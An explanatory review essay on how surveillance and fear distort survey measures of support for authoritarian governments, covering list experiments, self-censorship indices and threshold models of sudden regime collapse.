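In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu argues that people mind surveillance less when no human is watching them. In March 2019, 539 students at two Chinese universities read an invented story in which their university moved them to a worse dormitory without lowering the rent. They could complain to the education ministry, but the university might punish anyone it identified. Some students read that the university had promised benefits to fellow residents for secretly reporting names, some that it could monitor students' online activity, and some that it didn't know who had complained.

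Informers lowered trust in other students by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while digital monitoring lowered it by 0.6. Informers also lowered approval of the university, which Xu uses as a stand-in for the legitimacy of the government, by 1.4 points from an average of 5.2. Digital monitoring lowered it by only 0.3, which could be due to chance. But a fall of about 0.6, or 12 per cent of the average, is within the margin of error, so this result does not contradict the social credit experiment.

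Digital monitoring discouraged protest about as much as informers did. Students had expected about 44 per cent of the people in their residence to complain. Informers reduced this figure by 18 percentage points and digital monitoring by 16. If the same is true of state surveillance, a government can replace informers with software and deter nearly as many people while losing less approval.

The comparison somewhat favours digital monitoring, because the informer story also involved bribery and betrayal by neighbours. A story in which officials read students' messages aloud to one another might have caused as much offence. Xu's explanation fits the Chinese evidence on cameras, which record people without anyone visibly listening, but it fits the evidence on phones less well. Software can analyse phone use without any human presence, yet analysing phone use was the least popular measure in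 Chen and Zhan's survey.

Xu also looked for the effect outside an experiment. After explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people in August 2015, online censorship and surveillance increased about tenfold. In a national survey, internet users interviewed in the two weeks after the explosions had less confidence in free speech and in petitioning than those interviewed in the two weeks before. Their trust in other people did not change significantly. Their approval of the government fell, but Xu attributes this to the disaster itself, so this case provides little evidence on whether surveillance reduces support for a government.

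### Changed minds or changed answers

These experiments still ask people directly what they think, and support could have fallen for reasons other than learning. One is a demand effect, in which respondents guess what the researchers want to hear and say it. Respondents in Chen and Zhan's experiment read that the state "exploited these tools to suppress dissent", so they could easily guess the researchers' opinion. But people who were only trying to please the researchers would have lowered all their ratings by similar amounts, and ratings of phone monitoring fell about twice as much as ratings of cameras.

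Xu tested for demand effects by asking roughly two-thirds of the students the same questions before and after the story, and the rest only afterwards. If repeating the questions had made people adjust their answers to fit the study, the two groups' final answers would have differed. The answers were similar for approval and protest but not for trust, so the results on trust are less reliable.

Fear can distort the results in either direction. Respondents who read an openly critical text may conclude that criticism is allowed and admit to an objection they already had. The researchers would then mistake hidden opposition for the effect of new information. Other respondents may suspect a trap and tick "support" whatever they read, which would make the effect look smaller. Guo and Kostka think self-censorship probably led them to underestimate their effects.

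Chen and Zhan adjusted for self-censorship with a measure based on missing answers, like Shen and Truex's, and their results barely changed. But this measure cannot detect people who falsely ticked "support".

Running a list experiment within each information group would help, but it would require a very large sample. Even with 2,000 people in each of two groups, a list experiment of typical precision could reliably detect only effects of about 16 points or more. That might be enough to detect the effect for the Russian database, but not for Chinese street cameras.

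None of these studies followed up with respondents to see whether the effect lasted. Chen and Zhan took their examples from widely known incidents reported in state media, so some of the facts were not new, and the effect of a reminder may fade quickly. One of Guo and Kostka's interviewees was furious when they first encountered censorship, but the fury faded. Chen and Zhan accept that opposition could likewise turn into resigned acceptance, or grow if surveillance keeps expanding.

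The best-known case of a public learning about secret surveillance is Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures. According to the Benton Institute's *How Americans have viewed government surveillance and privacy since Snowden leaks*, which summarises Pew surveys, Americans' disapproval of the surveillance programme rose somewhat afterwards. The change was modest even though a free press had covered the story for months. In China, where censors can remove such a story, a comparable disclosure would probably reach fewer people and fade sooner.

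The Chinese experiments also used unrepresentative samples. Some recruited students or young internet users, and 62 per cent of Guo and Kostka's sample had a university education, compared with about 18 per cent of the population. Guo and Kostka found the strongest reactions among well-educated people from their late twenties to mid-thirties who followed foreign news, so the country as a whole might react less. In the social credit experiment, however, the students who relied on state media reacted most, which suggests the opposite. The Russian survey, which was weighted to represent the whole country, found a large effect, so the reaction is not confined to students.

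### How much support is left?

Most support for fixed cameras in China seems to survive. In the 2018 national survey, 82 per cent supported them. If those supporters reacted as Chen and Zhan's respondents did, reading about monitoring and repression would leave support at 70 per cent or more. Subtracting another 14 points for concealment, the average gap for support for authoritarian governments, would leave 56 per cent. Subtracting 28.5 points instead, which Carter and colleagues estimated for the Chinese Communist Party, would leave 42 per cent. These last two figures are probably too low, because some people who turned against cameras after reading the texts may already have been hiding their opposition, and would therefore be subtracted twice.

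Chen and Zhan's question did not mention facial recognition, but Guo and Kostka's story about cameras that record everyone's face also had no significant effect. So Chinese support for cameras does not seem to depend mainly on people not knowing what they record. Support for phone tracking is more vulnerable, since people were almost evenly divided on it after reading about its political uses.

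## Does being watched change what people tell a survey?

People who answer a survey about state surveillance may believe that the state can see their answers. Chen and Zhan's respondents, for example, rated phone monitoring on an online form. The more firmly respondents believe that the state can see their answers, the more reason they have to say they don't mind being watched. Surveillance could therefore raise its measured approval without changing anyone's opinion. Researchers have tried to measure this effect by reminding randomly chosen respondents that somebody may be watching.

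### A reminder in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan requires people to register their SIM cards with an identity document. In 2019 it also made internet users install a certificate that could decrypt their traffic, though the certificate was active for only about three weeks. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an online experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023.

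All three groups read that their answers would remain confidential. The first group read nothing more, the second also read that encryption made it impossible to track their data, and the third also read that the government might get information about their online activity from their internet provider. All three were then asked whether four things were justified. Three were politically sensitive, and the fourth, working more than 50 hours a week, was a placebo. Karpa counted "prefer not to answer" as self-censorship. The table gives the weighted results from Karpa's preprint of the article.

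| Is this justified? | Refused to answer, no extra text | Change after surveillance reminder (points) | Change after privacy promise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesting for political change | 28.5% | +4.2 | +1.1 |
| Helping Russia avoid Western sanctions | 31.7% | +2.5 | −1.0 |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 31.8% | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| Working more than 50 hours a week | 21.7% | −0.4 | −2.1 |

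The reminder raised refusals on the three sensitive questions by an average of 3.3 points. Most of the evidence comes from the question about protest, since the change on sanctions could be due to chance and the change on the invasion is borderline. The reminder had no effect on the question about working hours, so it did not make people more cautious about everything.

The 3.3 points are the effect of reading one extra sentence. They don't measure the effect of living under surveillance, because people who did not read the reminder live in the same country and may already have had the same worry. Those people refused the sensitive questions about 9 points more often than they refused the placebo. Some of that gap probably comes from people who had no opinion on sanctions or the war, rather than from caution.

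Refusals can also change the apparent balance of opinion. After the reminder, the share calling the invasion unjustified fell by 4.2 points, while the share calling it justified rose by 0.9 points. Among people who gave an opinion, support for the invasion therefore rose from 37 to 40 per cent. A change of that size could be due to chance, but it shows how measured support can rise when only critics withhold their views.

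Refusals rose by 6.1 points among the third of respondents who followed foreign media and by only 0.9 among the rest. Karpa thinks better-informed people recognise dangerous questions more easily. People who followed foreign media were still more willing to answer overall, and Karpa accepts that the others may already have been refusing so often that a reminder could add few more refusals. If a survey on surveillance has the same problem, it will lose answers from the people who know most about the subject.

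The promise of encryption changed refusals by only 0.3 points on average and, allowing for chance, is unlikely to have reduced them by more than about 1.5. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that the promise added little to the confidentiality assurance everyone had read. Respondents may also not have believed the promise. The researchers paid them through their phone numbers, which the state can link to names, so anyone who knew this had good reason to doubt that their answers were untraceable.

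Karpa also cites the World Values Survey, in which about 32 per cent of people in Kazakhstan said the government should have the right to monitor e-mail and other internet communication, compared with 61 per cent in China. Other studies have found more self-censorship in China. Karpa suggests that approving of surveillance may help people cope with it. Fear of giving the wrong answer would produce the same pattern, and comparing two countries cannot separate these explanations.

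### Leaving the survey

People who feel watched can also stop taking part. In *Evade and Deceive?*, Eck, Hatz and colleagues (2021) place reactions to surveillance on a spectrum from evasion to deception that includes opting out, self-censorship and preference falsification. They tested these reactions in Japan, where the law protects free speech and people have little reason to expect punishment for an opinion.

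One of the researchers describes the experiment in a newspaper commentary, Crabtree (2020), *Japanese Distrust of Government Stalls Adoption of My Number Card*. In June 2018 the researchers asked 4,514 people about eight issues, including same-sex marriage, nuclear weapons and the ruling party. Some respondents first read that a company was monitoring their online activity, and others that the government was. They then let some people answer "no opinion" and told others they could leave the survey but would lose their payment of up to 130 yen. The government warning made people 8 points more likely to leave, but the company warning made no difference.

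Fear of arrest is an unlikely explanation in Japan. Many of those who left may have objected to the government collecting their opinions. If so, a survey that seems connected to the state will tend to lose the people who most dislike state surveillance. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a surveillance policy and 40 oppose it, and 10 of the opponents leave when they read the notice about data use. Support among those who remain is 60 of 90, or 67 per cent, although nobody has lied or skipped a question. An indirect method would not correct this, because it protects only people who take part.

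In Kazakhstan, only 25 people left the survey after reading the texts, and no more left after the surveillance reminder than after the neutral text. Respondents there could refuse individual questions and still be paid, whereas the Japanese respondents who left expected to lose their payment. People probably avoid questions in whichever way the questionnaire makes easiest. A survey without a "don't know" option may therefore lose more people or collect more false answers.

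There is also evidence that being watched matters less than this. Shen and Truex cite experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers when told that a survey was affiliated with the Communist Party. Respondents may not have been afraid of the party seeing their answers, or they may have assumed that it could see them even before they were told of the affiliation.

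### Counting the people who won't answer

Researchers can also look for self-censorship in existing surveys, without running an experiment as Karpa did. Shen and Truex calculated their index of missing answers to questions about the regime for 59 national samples from authoritarian countries, and the scores varied much more than those of democracies. Morocco, Egypt and Jordan had high scores in some years, as China did, but Singapore, Thailand and Zimbabwe showed little sign of self-censorship.

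Scores were 2 to 4 points lower in autocracies that elect their ruler, perhaps because people there are used to hearing criticism of the person in power. Scores were not reliably higher under more repressive governments. In China, older people, women, rural residents and people outside the party had higher scores, while the youngest respondents skipped sensitive questions about as often as people in Western democracies.

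Shamaileh, in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates*, argues that the index fails where it matters most. A little fear may push a critic towards "don't know", but greater fear may push the same person on to "quite a lot of confidence". Shamaileh models this by numbering the answers from 1, no confidence in the government, to 5, a great deal, with "don't know" in the middle at 3. A respondent whose true view is t gives the answer closest to

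(5d + ct) / (d + c)

where d is the expected cost of disagreeing with the government and c is how much the person dislikes misstating their own view. The result is an average of the government's preferred answer, 5, and the person's true view. For a person with no confidence in the government (t = 1) and c at 0.2, the answers change as follows.

| Cost of disagreeing (d) | Result of the formula | Answer given |
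|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | None at all |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | Not very much |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | Don't know |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | Quite a lot |

As repression grows, the share of "don't know" answers first rises and then falls, so a free country and a very repressive one can have the same score on an index based on those answers. Shamaileh simulated three countries with the same mix of opinions, and all three scored 4.2 points. About 42 per cent of people in each were critics of the government, but in the most repressive country none of them said so.

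A real case in the World Values Survey looks similar. In Uzbekistan, fewer than 3 per cent of respondents expressed a lack of confidence in the government and fewer than 2 per cent did not answer, so the country has a low score. Pakistan had a high score in 2001, yet more than half of its respondents openly said they had little or no confidence in the government.

Shamaileh's argument depends on the government disliking "don't know" more than mild praise. If officials punish only open criticism, silence is safe and the index should work, as Shamaileh accepts. But to use the index, a researcher must already know which kind of country it is, and that is much of what the index was supposed to reveal. Chen and Zhan adjusted their results for self-censorship using a measure of missing answers, which has the same weakness. Karpa's reminder raised refusals, which suggests that fear in Kazakhstan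 is at a level where people still choose silence. In a harsher country, the same reminder might lower refusals and raise declared support, and a researcher who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that people had become more candid.

### Sorting respondents by their pattern of answers

Someone who hides an opinion on one question may reveal it on another. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, look for such people with latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. The method assumes that each group's answers follow a bell curve around that group's averages, and it finds the group sizes and averages that best fit the data. Researchers choose the number of groups, guided by measures of fit.

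Under this approach, sincere supporters should praise the government throughout, candid critics should criticise it throughout, and people who hide their views should praise it on sensitive questions and criticise it on others. Baik and Shen first tested the method on an invented survey of 1,000 people, about 30 per cent of whom hid their views in this way, and it sorted 96 per cent of the sample correctly. This shows that the method works if people who hide their views behave as the theory predicts.

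The real data came from a 2006 survey in Shanghai. During the survey, the party dismissed the city's leader, Chen Liangyu, for corruption, which many saw as a political purge. Jiang and Yang had already used his dismissal to study preference falsification.

| Group | Interviewed before the purge (119 people) | Interviewed after the purge (281 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently loyal answers | 63% | 65% |
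| Consistently critical answers | 37% | 6% |
| Mixed answers | none found | 29% |

People in the mixed group tended either to agree that it is always correct to follow the government or to skip that question. But many disagreed that courts should follow the government's decisions, or distrusted official information about corruption. Plausibly, many critics became careful about the most obviously political question after the purge but still answered the others frankly.

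Baik and Shen warn that mixed answers don't prove people are hiding their views. Somebody can sincerely support the government and still want independent courts, and an inattentive person gives mixed answers too. People who conceal their views on every question give the same answers as loyal supporters, so the 65 per cent may include some of them. Baik and Shen advise using the method only to estimate rough proportions, never to label individuals. The samples are also small, and the software can detect an extra group more easily in the second because it is more than twice the size of the first.

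This limits the method's usefulness for measuring consent to surveillance. It could find people who approve of cameras in general but object whenever a question describes a particular use. Such people might be hiding opposition, or they might have thought about the matter and drawn distinctions, as informed supporters would.

### When the questionnaire is the monitor

People sometimes have good reason to fear that their survey answers will reach the state. Late in 2025, Meduza, a Russian news outlet that the Kremlin has outlawed, described a wave of questionnaires that Russian universities had sent their students in *'Do you think Putin is doing a good job?'* Universities began surveying students about the war in spring 2022, and early questions asked about their willingness to join anti-government strikes. Meduza knew of at least eight surveys in seven regions in 2025. One asked whether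 students would reverse the decision to start the war if they could go back in time. Another asked whether Putin was doing a good job, and a student said that survey was not anonymous.

The pollster behind these surveys, Neravnodushny Chelovek ("The Concerned Person"), is a joint project of the education ministry, a state university and the state-owned polling centre VTsIOM. More than 450 universities share data with it. Students must register through the social network VKontakte, although the pollster says it anonymises the results in its database. A psychologist at a Russian college told the student publication Groza that the authorities use student surveys to identify "risk groups", and that colleges must give their records to the police and the security service on request. Groza did not corroborate these claims.

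The historian Dmitry Dubrovsky gave Meduza a less sinister explanation, that universities run the surveys to show officials they are carrying out youth policy. He also suspects that most students who complete them don't answer honestly. The students Meduza interviewed said they and their classmates did not take the surveys seriously.

Even if no one has been punished for an answer, these surveys make honest polling harder. A student who had to log in with a personal account to rate Putin has little reason to believe the next pollster who promises anonymity. Shamaileh notes that in many countries a large share of respondents appear to think the government is behind the surveys they answer.

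### Is a list anonymous on a watched phone?

Most of the Chinese list experiments ran online, where respondents may assume that an official can read everything on the screen. Reporting only the number of items they agree with still hides some of their views from that official, but how much it hides depends on how popular the government is.

Suppose that 80 per cent of people support the government. Whether or not they support it, 10 per cent agree with none of the three control items, 40 per cent with one, 40 per cent with two and 10 per cent with all three. An official who sees the counts from the longer list could work out the following.

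| Count on the long list | Share of respondents | Chance that the person is an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 34% | 6% |
| 4 | 8% | 0% |

Only a count of 0 proves that a respondent opposes surveillance, but a count of 1 raises the chance that they do from 20 to 50 per cent. Half the people who honestly report 1 are supporters, and they have as much reason as the opponents to worry about reporting it. If everyone with a count of 0 or 1 reported 2 instead, the estimate of support would rise from 80 to 100 per cent. If half of them did, it would rise to 90 per cent.

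Few respondents would make this calculation. Many probably have only a vague feeling that a low number looks bad, or that any survey naming the leader is risky. Either feeling would make a list experiment overstate support, whereas artificial deflation makes it understate support.

Researchers could test this directly by reminding some respondents of surveillance before giving them the list. If people trust the list, the reminder should make them less willing to answer direct questions but leave the list estimate unchanged. Karpa collected data for a list experiment in Kazakhstan but left it out of the article, partly on reviewers' advice. The experiment was probably too small to settle the matter, because detecting an effect as small as 3.3 points on a list would take nearly 100,000 people, using Blair and colleagues' typical values.

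### Answers written by AI

Researchers who run online surveys also assume that a person is answering. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* tested this on Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 American, British and Canadian workers with the 712,930 submissions they had made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 per cent of the submissions, and 5 per cent of the workers made 64 per cent of those ChatGPT-assisted submissions. The paper also cites research estimating that AI agents completing studies by themselves make up no more than 1 per cent of respondents on most platforms.

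If 1 per cent of respondents used a chatbot to answer, it would have little effect on a list experiment. Even if the chatbot gave the same count on either list, an estimate of 90 per cent support would fall by less than a point. Russian and Chinese panels may be different, and nobody appears to have made a comparable check there.

The same study also provides a check on the list experiment itself. When the researchers asked another 2,500 workers whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, 11 per cent said so directly and a double list experiment estimated 14 per cent. Among the workers who shared their histories, 68 per cent had done it. Those workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly, as did about 63 per cent of the people surveyed. If the weekly users in the survey behaved like the workers who shared their histories, roughly 43 per cent of the survey sample must have used AI, and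 the list experiment detected only a third of them. Some people may have forgotten a single use years earlier, and the workers who shared their histories may be unusual. Still, the list experiment seems to have missed much of what people were hiding, as happened with the Mississippi referendum.

Checks against bots and careless workers make survey data more reliable, but they also require pollsters to collect and link more information about each person. This gives respondents who fear being identified more reason to be cautious. To keep out duplicates and cheats, Karpa's survey limited the number of responses from each internet address and accepted each phone number only once. The Prolific study recommends tracking the quality of each worker's answers across many studies.

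Some researchers want to replace respondents with a language model told to answer as, for example, a 45-year-old teacher in Wuhan. This is cheap, and fear of being watched can't change the simulated answers. But language models learn largely from what people have written, and people in a censored country mostly publish what they consider safe. A model could reproduce these public views very accurately while capturing little of what people privately think. Models also have their own tendencies. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) ran list experiments on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all three showed some agreement that mass surveillance "can sometimes be justified". A simulated population might therefore approve of surveillance more than the real one does.

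## Can a government that looks popular fall suddenly?

Even a survey that correctly recorded everyone's private opinion would not show how secure a government is. Whether people act on their opinions depends partly on how many others they expect to join them, so two populations with the same opinions can behave very differently. Kuran used this to explain why some governments have collapsed when hardly anyone, including their opponents, thought they were weak.

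### Ten people and one changed threshold

The simplest version of the argument comes from sociology. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will protest alone, while someone with a threshold of 5 will wait until 5 others are protesting.

Suppose that ten people oppose a government, and each will protest once a certain number of others are protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 protests alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still protest, but nobody would join.

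| Thresholds of the ten opponents | Number who protest |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In Granovetter's own example of 100 people, the same change reduces a riot of 100 to a single rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but he remarks that newspapers would describe the first as radicals rioting and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker break a window.

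If the ten opponents live among 30 people who support the government, a perfect list experiment would report 75 per cent support whether one person protests or ten do. It could even rank two countries in the wrong order by how many people would protest. In another country, 30 of 40 people might oppose the government, each willing to join a protest as soon as one other person had. A perfect list experiment would put support there at 25 per cent, but there would be no protest because nobody would go first.

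A list experiment estimates the average of people's private opinions. It doesn't measure how many others would have to oppose the government openly before each opponent did, or how many other opponents each one thinks there are. So even an accurate estimate of sincere support for the Russian or Chinese government can't show by itself whether that government is stable or fragile.

### How fear and expectation set the threshold

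In Kuran's model, thresholds come from the trade-off between reputation and integrity that also produces preference falsification. A simplified version with invented values shows how. Let S be the share of people expected to side with the opposition, and x a person's private preference, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's. Suppose that each camp's reward grows with its expected size, but that the government, which controls jobs and police, can offer twice as much as the opposition. The person gets 2(1 − S) + (1 − x) from backing the government and S + x from backing the opposition. The opposition is the better choice when

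S ≥ 1 − 2x/3

If the government loses its advantage and the two camps' rewards become equal, the condition becomes S ≥ 1 − x.

| Private preference (x) | Joins the opposition at, if the government offers double | Joins the opposition at, if rewards are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 80% |

While the government has its advantage, even its most committed opponents won't protest until a third of the population has, so nobody does. Once the advantage is gone, those opponents will protest alone and others may follow, even though private opinions are the same in both columns.

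Kuran concludes that a revolution can be helped along by rising private discontent, a change in the rewards and punishments for taking sides, or a growing expectation that the opposition will be larger. Rising discontent helps prepare a revolution but cannot set one off by itself. A list experiment measures private discontent but not the other two factors.

The cases Kuran describes fit this account. The Shah of Iran gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians before military tribunals, partly to forestall pressure from US President Jimmy Carter. These measures were popular, but they also made opposition safer. The Ayatollah Khomeini then organised strikes and demonstrations to convince the Shah's supporters that he would soon fall. In Petrograd in February 1917, people queuing for food, workers locked out of a large factory, off-duty soldiers and Women's Day marchers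 happened to fill the streets at the same time, and the inexperienced regiments sent to control the crowds fell apart.

Real people do not follow thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members sometimes join too early or too late. A small amount of this randomness largely removed the unpredictability in Granovetter's example. In the group of ten where only one person protests, suppose that each of the two people with threshold 2 has a one-in-ten chance each day of joining the lone protester anyway. If either joins, the rest follow. The chance of this happening is 19 per cent on any one day and 88 per cent over ten days.

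Private opinion may therefore be a better guide to the likelihood of protest than the ten-person example suggests, because the absence of one person willing to join next rarely stops a crowd for long. But the calculation assumes that the lone protester is still in the square after ten days, which a government can prevent by quickly identifying and arresting people. Macy and Evtushenko also found that randomness can start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first, so a government facing many cautious opponents is less safe than the simple model implies.

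### News that the president is less popular

Kuran's thresholds depend on second-order beliefs, or what people think other people think. If these beliefs affect support, a government gains some of its support by looking popular.

*Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2023) tested this in four Russian surveys in 2020 and 2021, when about two-thirds of Russians told pollsters they supported Putin. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that this was a strong and stable majority. Others read that only this share of people supported him and that his rating was lower than in recent years. Both descriptions were true, since his approval had been above 80 per cent for almost four years after the annexation of Crimea. A control group read neither. The table shows how support differed from the control group's.

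| Survey | Respondents | Support in control group | Change after "strong majority" (points) | Change after "lower than before" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020, face to face | 1,554 | 63% | −2 | −8 |
| June 2021, online | 1,503 | 52% | +1 | −6 |
| August 2021, online | 16,329 | 56% | 0 | −11 |
| August 2021, list experiment | 14,582 | 56% | −5 | −12 |
| September 2021, face to face | 1,277 | 67% | −2 | −7 |

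The unfavourable description lowered support every time, while the changes after the favourable one were all small enough to be due to chance. Buckley and colleagues suggest that people already believed most of the favourable description. Their evidence for this is weak, because in December 2021 only about 42 per cent of Russians thought most citizens supported the president. They also argue that respondents trying to please the researchers would have reacted to both descriptions.

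The list experiment was meant to show whether people had changed their minds or only become more willing to admit their opposition. If they had only become more candid, stated support would have fallen but the list estimate would not. Both fell by about the same amount, so Buckley and colleagues conclude that the change was sincere. Artificial deflation should not affect this comparison much, because it should lower the estimate by a similar amount whichever description people read. However, the list result has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the sincere fall could have been as small as 4 points, with greater candour accounting for the other 7 points of the fall in stated support.

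The control group's list estimate was the same as its direct answer, whereas Frye and colleagues found gaps of about 20 points in face-to-face interviews in the same year. This is another reason to doubt that any one Russian gap measures hidden opposition.

A fall in support of 6 to 11 points could lead to further falls, since each one makes the president look less popular. How far support falls depends on how strongly people respond. Suppose each 10-point fall in perceived support lowers actual support by 5 points, and people soon notice the new level. An initial fall of 10 points then leads to further falls of 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. If each 10-point fall lowered support by 9 points instead, the total would be 100, and the government would lose all its support. The experiment cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because it did not measure how far the descriptions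 changed people's beliefs about Putin's popularity.

Russian polling history suggests that people's response to a leader's falling approval is well short of what would cause a runaway collapse. Putin's approval fell steeply in 2018 after an unpopular pension reform, and Levada published the figures. Approval then stayed just above 60 per cent until the end of 2021. If the population had been on the edge of a cascade, approval would probably have kept falling, although people may react differently once support drops below half.

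Beliefs about what the majority thinks can also raise approval, as they seem to have done after the annexation of Crimea. Hale calls this a reputational cascade. Buckley and colleagues expect support that people adopted because it had become normal to collapse more abruptly than support based on intimidation or ideology, but they have not tested this prediction.

### Criticising a law in China

Stating less support for a president in a survey is very different from protesting. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, measured whether people would send the Chinese government a comment on a proposed law, which is closer to political action. The draft, published in September 2023, would have let police detain people for clothing or speech that harmed national sentiments. About 100,000 people commented on it through the official website, compared with a median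 of 322 for other draft laws.

While the consultation was open, the researchers recruited 2,122 people online. Randomly chosen groups watched one-minute videos that had been circulating on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some supported the law and questioned its critics' motives, and others criticised its vague wording. Everyone could then write a comment, which the researchers submitted anonymously.

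In the control group, which saw no video, 11.4 per cent wrote a comment opposing the law and 5.6 per cent wrote one supporting it. Nationalist videos lowered the share opposing it by 4.8 percentage points and raised the share supporting it by 4.0. Critical videos raised the share opposing it by 6.6 points. The most effective nationalist video was an emotional one whose narrator disparaged the law's opponents. People who saw both kinds of video commented much as the control group did.

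Respondents also rated, from 1 to 10, how unpatriotic they considered the law's critics and how unpatriotic they thought other people would consider those critics. The average was 5.1 for their own view and 5.6 for other people's. The two scales had differently worded end points, so the half-point difference is weak evidence that people overestimate others' intolerance. But respondents' beliefs about other people's views were about as good as their own views at predicting whether they would write a critical comment.

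Fisman and colleagues then showed 536 new people either the calm or the emotional nationalist video. Afterwards they told everybody that earlier respondents had given critics an average score of 5.14, just below the midpoint of the scale. The emotional video no longer had more effect than the calm one. The researchers infer that the videos work largely by changing what people think others will tolerate.

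This follow-up is weaker evidence than the main experiment. Everyone in it read the average score, so the researchers could compare informed people only with an earlier sample, surveyed up to three weeks before. The difference between the samples was statistically significant for supporting comments but not for opposing ones, though the new sample was too small to rule out a large effect on opposing comments. Beliefs about others probably account for some of the videos' influence, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

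In a separate list experiment with 312 people, few seemed to expect the government to punish critics of the law. The sample was small and the method may undercount, so this doesn't show that fear of punishment was unimportant. If fear of neighbours' disapproval keeps many critics quiet, a government can discourage dissent without threatening anybody, and a survey about fear of the state would miss this pressure.

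### Has measured hidden opposition ever predicted unrest?

Nobody appears to have shown that a list experiment, or any other indirect estimate, gave warning of an uprising. There has been little opportunity to test whether such estimates can. The list experiments on authoritarian governments that Blair and colleagues collected came from Russia and China, where no revolution has followed. A proper test would need repeated estimates from many countries, including some where the government later fell.

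The closest thing to a successful forecast came from surveys that asked people direct questions. The results led Yang Guansan to warn the Chinese leadership of unrest before the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The respondents complained openly, so the surveys did not detect hidden opposition.

Kuran's main evidence is that well-informed people failed to foresee past revolutions. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study called the country an island of stability. In the spring of 1978 even Khomeini privately told close associates that the Shah would put down the revolt. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland early in 1917, did not expect people his age to live to see the revolution in Russia. Three days before the Romanovs fell, the British ambassador in Petrograd reported some disorders but "nothing serious".

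Kuran chose these cases because they were surprising, and they don't include governments that looked secure and stayed in power for decades. They therefore can't show how often a government that looks popular is really close to collapse. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* reports a computer simulation of Kuran's theory in which such cascades were possible but rare. The theory is also hard to disprove, because a quiet country may have no hidden opposition or a great deal that nobody has noticed.

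Surveys conducted after a revolution have a different problem. Kuran points out that once a government has fallen, people have good reason to exaggerate how early they turned against it, which makes the revolution look more predictable than it was. Using interviews from 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp argues that East German protesters overestimated their chance of changing the regime. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann praised the survey research by Opp and colleagues but questioned its data and theory. If Opp is right, unrealistic optimism may have lowered some people's thresholds, but the people he interviewed were recalling their expectations after the government had fallen.

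In 1989 Kuran was cautiously hopeful that pollsters would learn to make such forecasts. He defined a country's revolutionary potential as the size of the possible swing to the opposition minus the size of the shock needed to start it. If open opposition could jump from nothing to 80 per cent of the population, but only after a shock that made half the population seem opposed, the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If it could jump to 100 per cent after a shock of 20 per cent, the potential is 0.8. Kuran thought that work by the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, might soon make it possible to track this number. He also warned that publishing a high figure might start a revolution, or prompt the government to prevent one.

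Kuran's later writing was less optimistic, as the title of Kuran (1995), *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, shows. After protests spread from Tunisia across the Arab world, he argued in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from expressing their preferences.

### Approval that governments earn or manufacture

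Many political scientists think modern autocrats are popular mainly for reasons other than fear. Beatriz Magaloni, who studied Mexico's long-ruling party, and Daniel Treisman, who studied Russian presidents, both trace support to how well people think the government performs. In a second account, Treisman and Sergei Guriev argue that rulers manufacture approval through propaganda, censorship and rigged elections, and use open repression sparingly. If either account is right, most people who say they support the government mean it, and there may be too few secret opponents for Kuran's cascade.

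Earned approval should also fall in ways surveys can detect. When Putin raised the pension age, Russians became less satisfied and told pollsters so. A government whose support rests on results can still lose it, but its private and public popularity would decline together, giving the government and its opponents some warning.

The Chinese videos show how manufactured approval might work. On Douyin and a rival platform, supportive videos received nearly 90 per cent of the views of the 50 most relevant videos about the law. Fisman and colleagues have no direct evidence that the government arranged this. The videos' effect had disappeared among the roughly 15 per cent of participants who answered again six or twelve months later, so a government that relies on such persuasion has to keep repeating it.

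Some opinions are harder to manipulate. Pan and Xu (2025), in *Gauging preference stability under authoritarianism*, asked Chinese city dwellers the same policy questions a month apart. On political freedoms, the economy, nationalism and traditional values, the correlation between the two sets of answers was about 0.75, similar to that in American surveys. The researchers avoided the most sensitive subjects to reduce false answers, so the result doesn't show how firmly people support or oppose the leadership. But it suggests that propaganda does not easily change people's political values, and that some citizens hold lasting views that differ from the party's. Pan and Xu think that pressure to conform probably leads many of them to hide those views, leaving rulers poorly informed.

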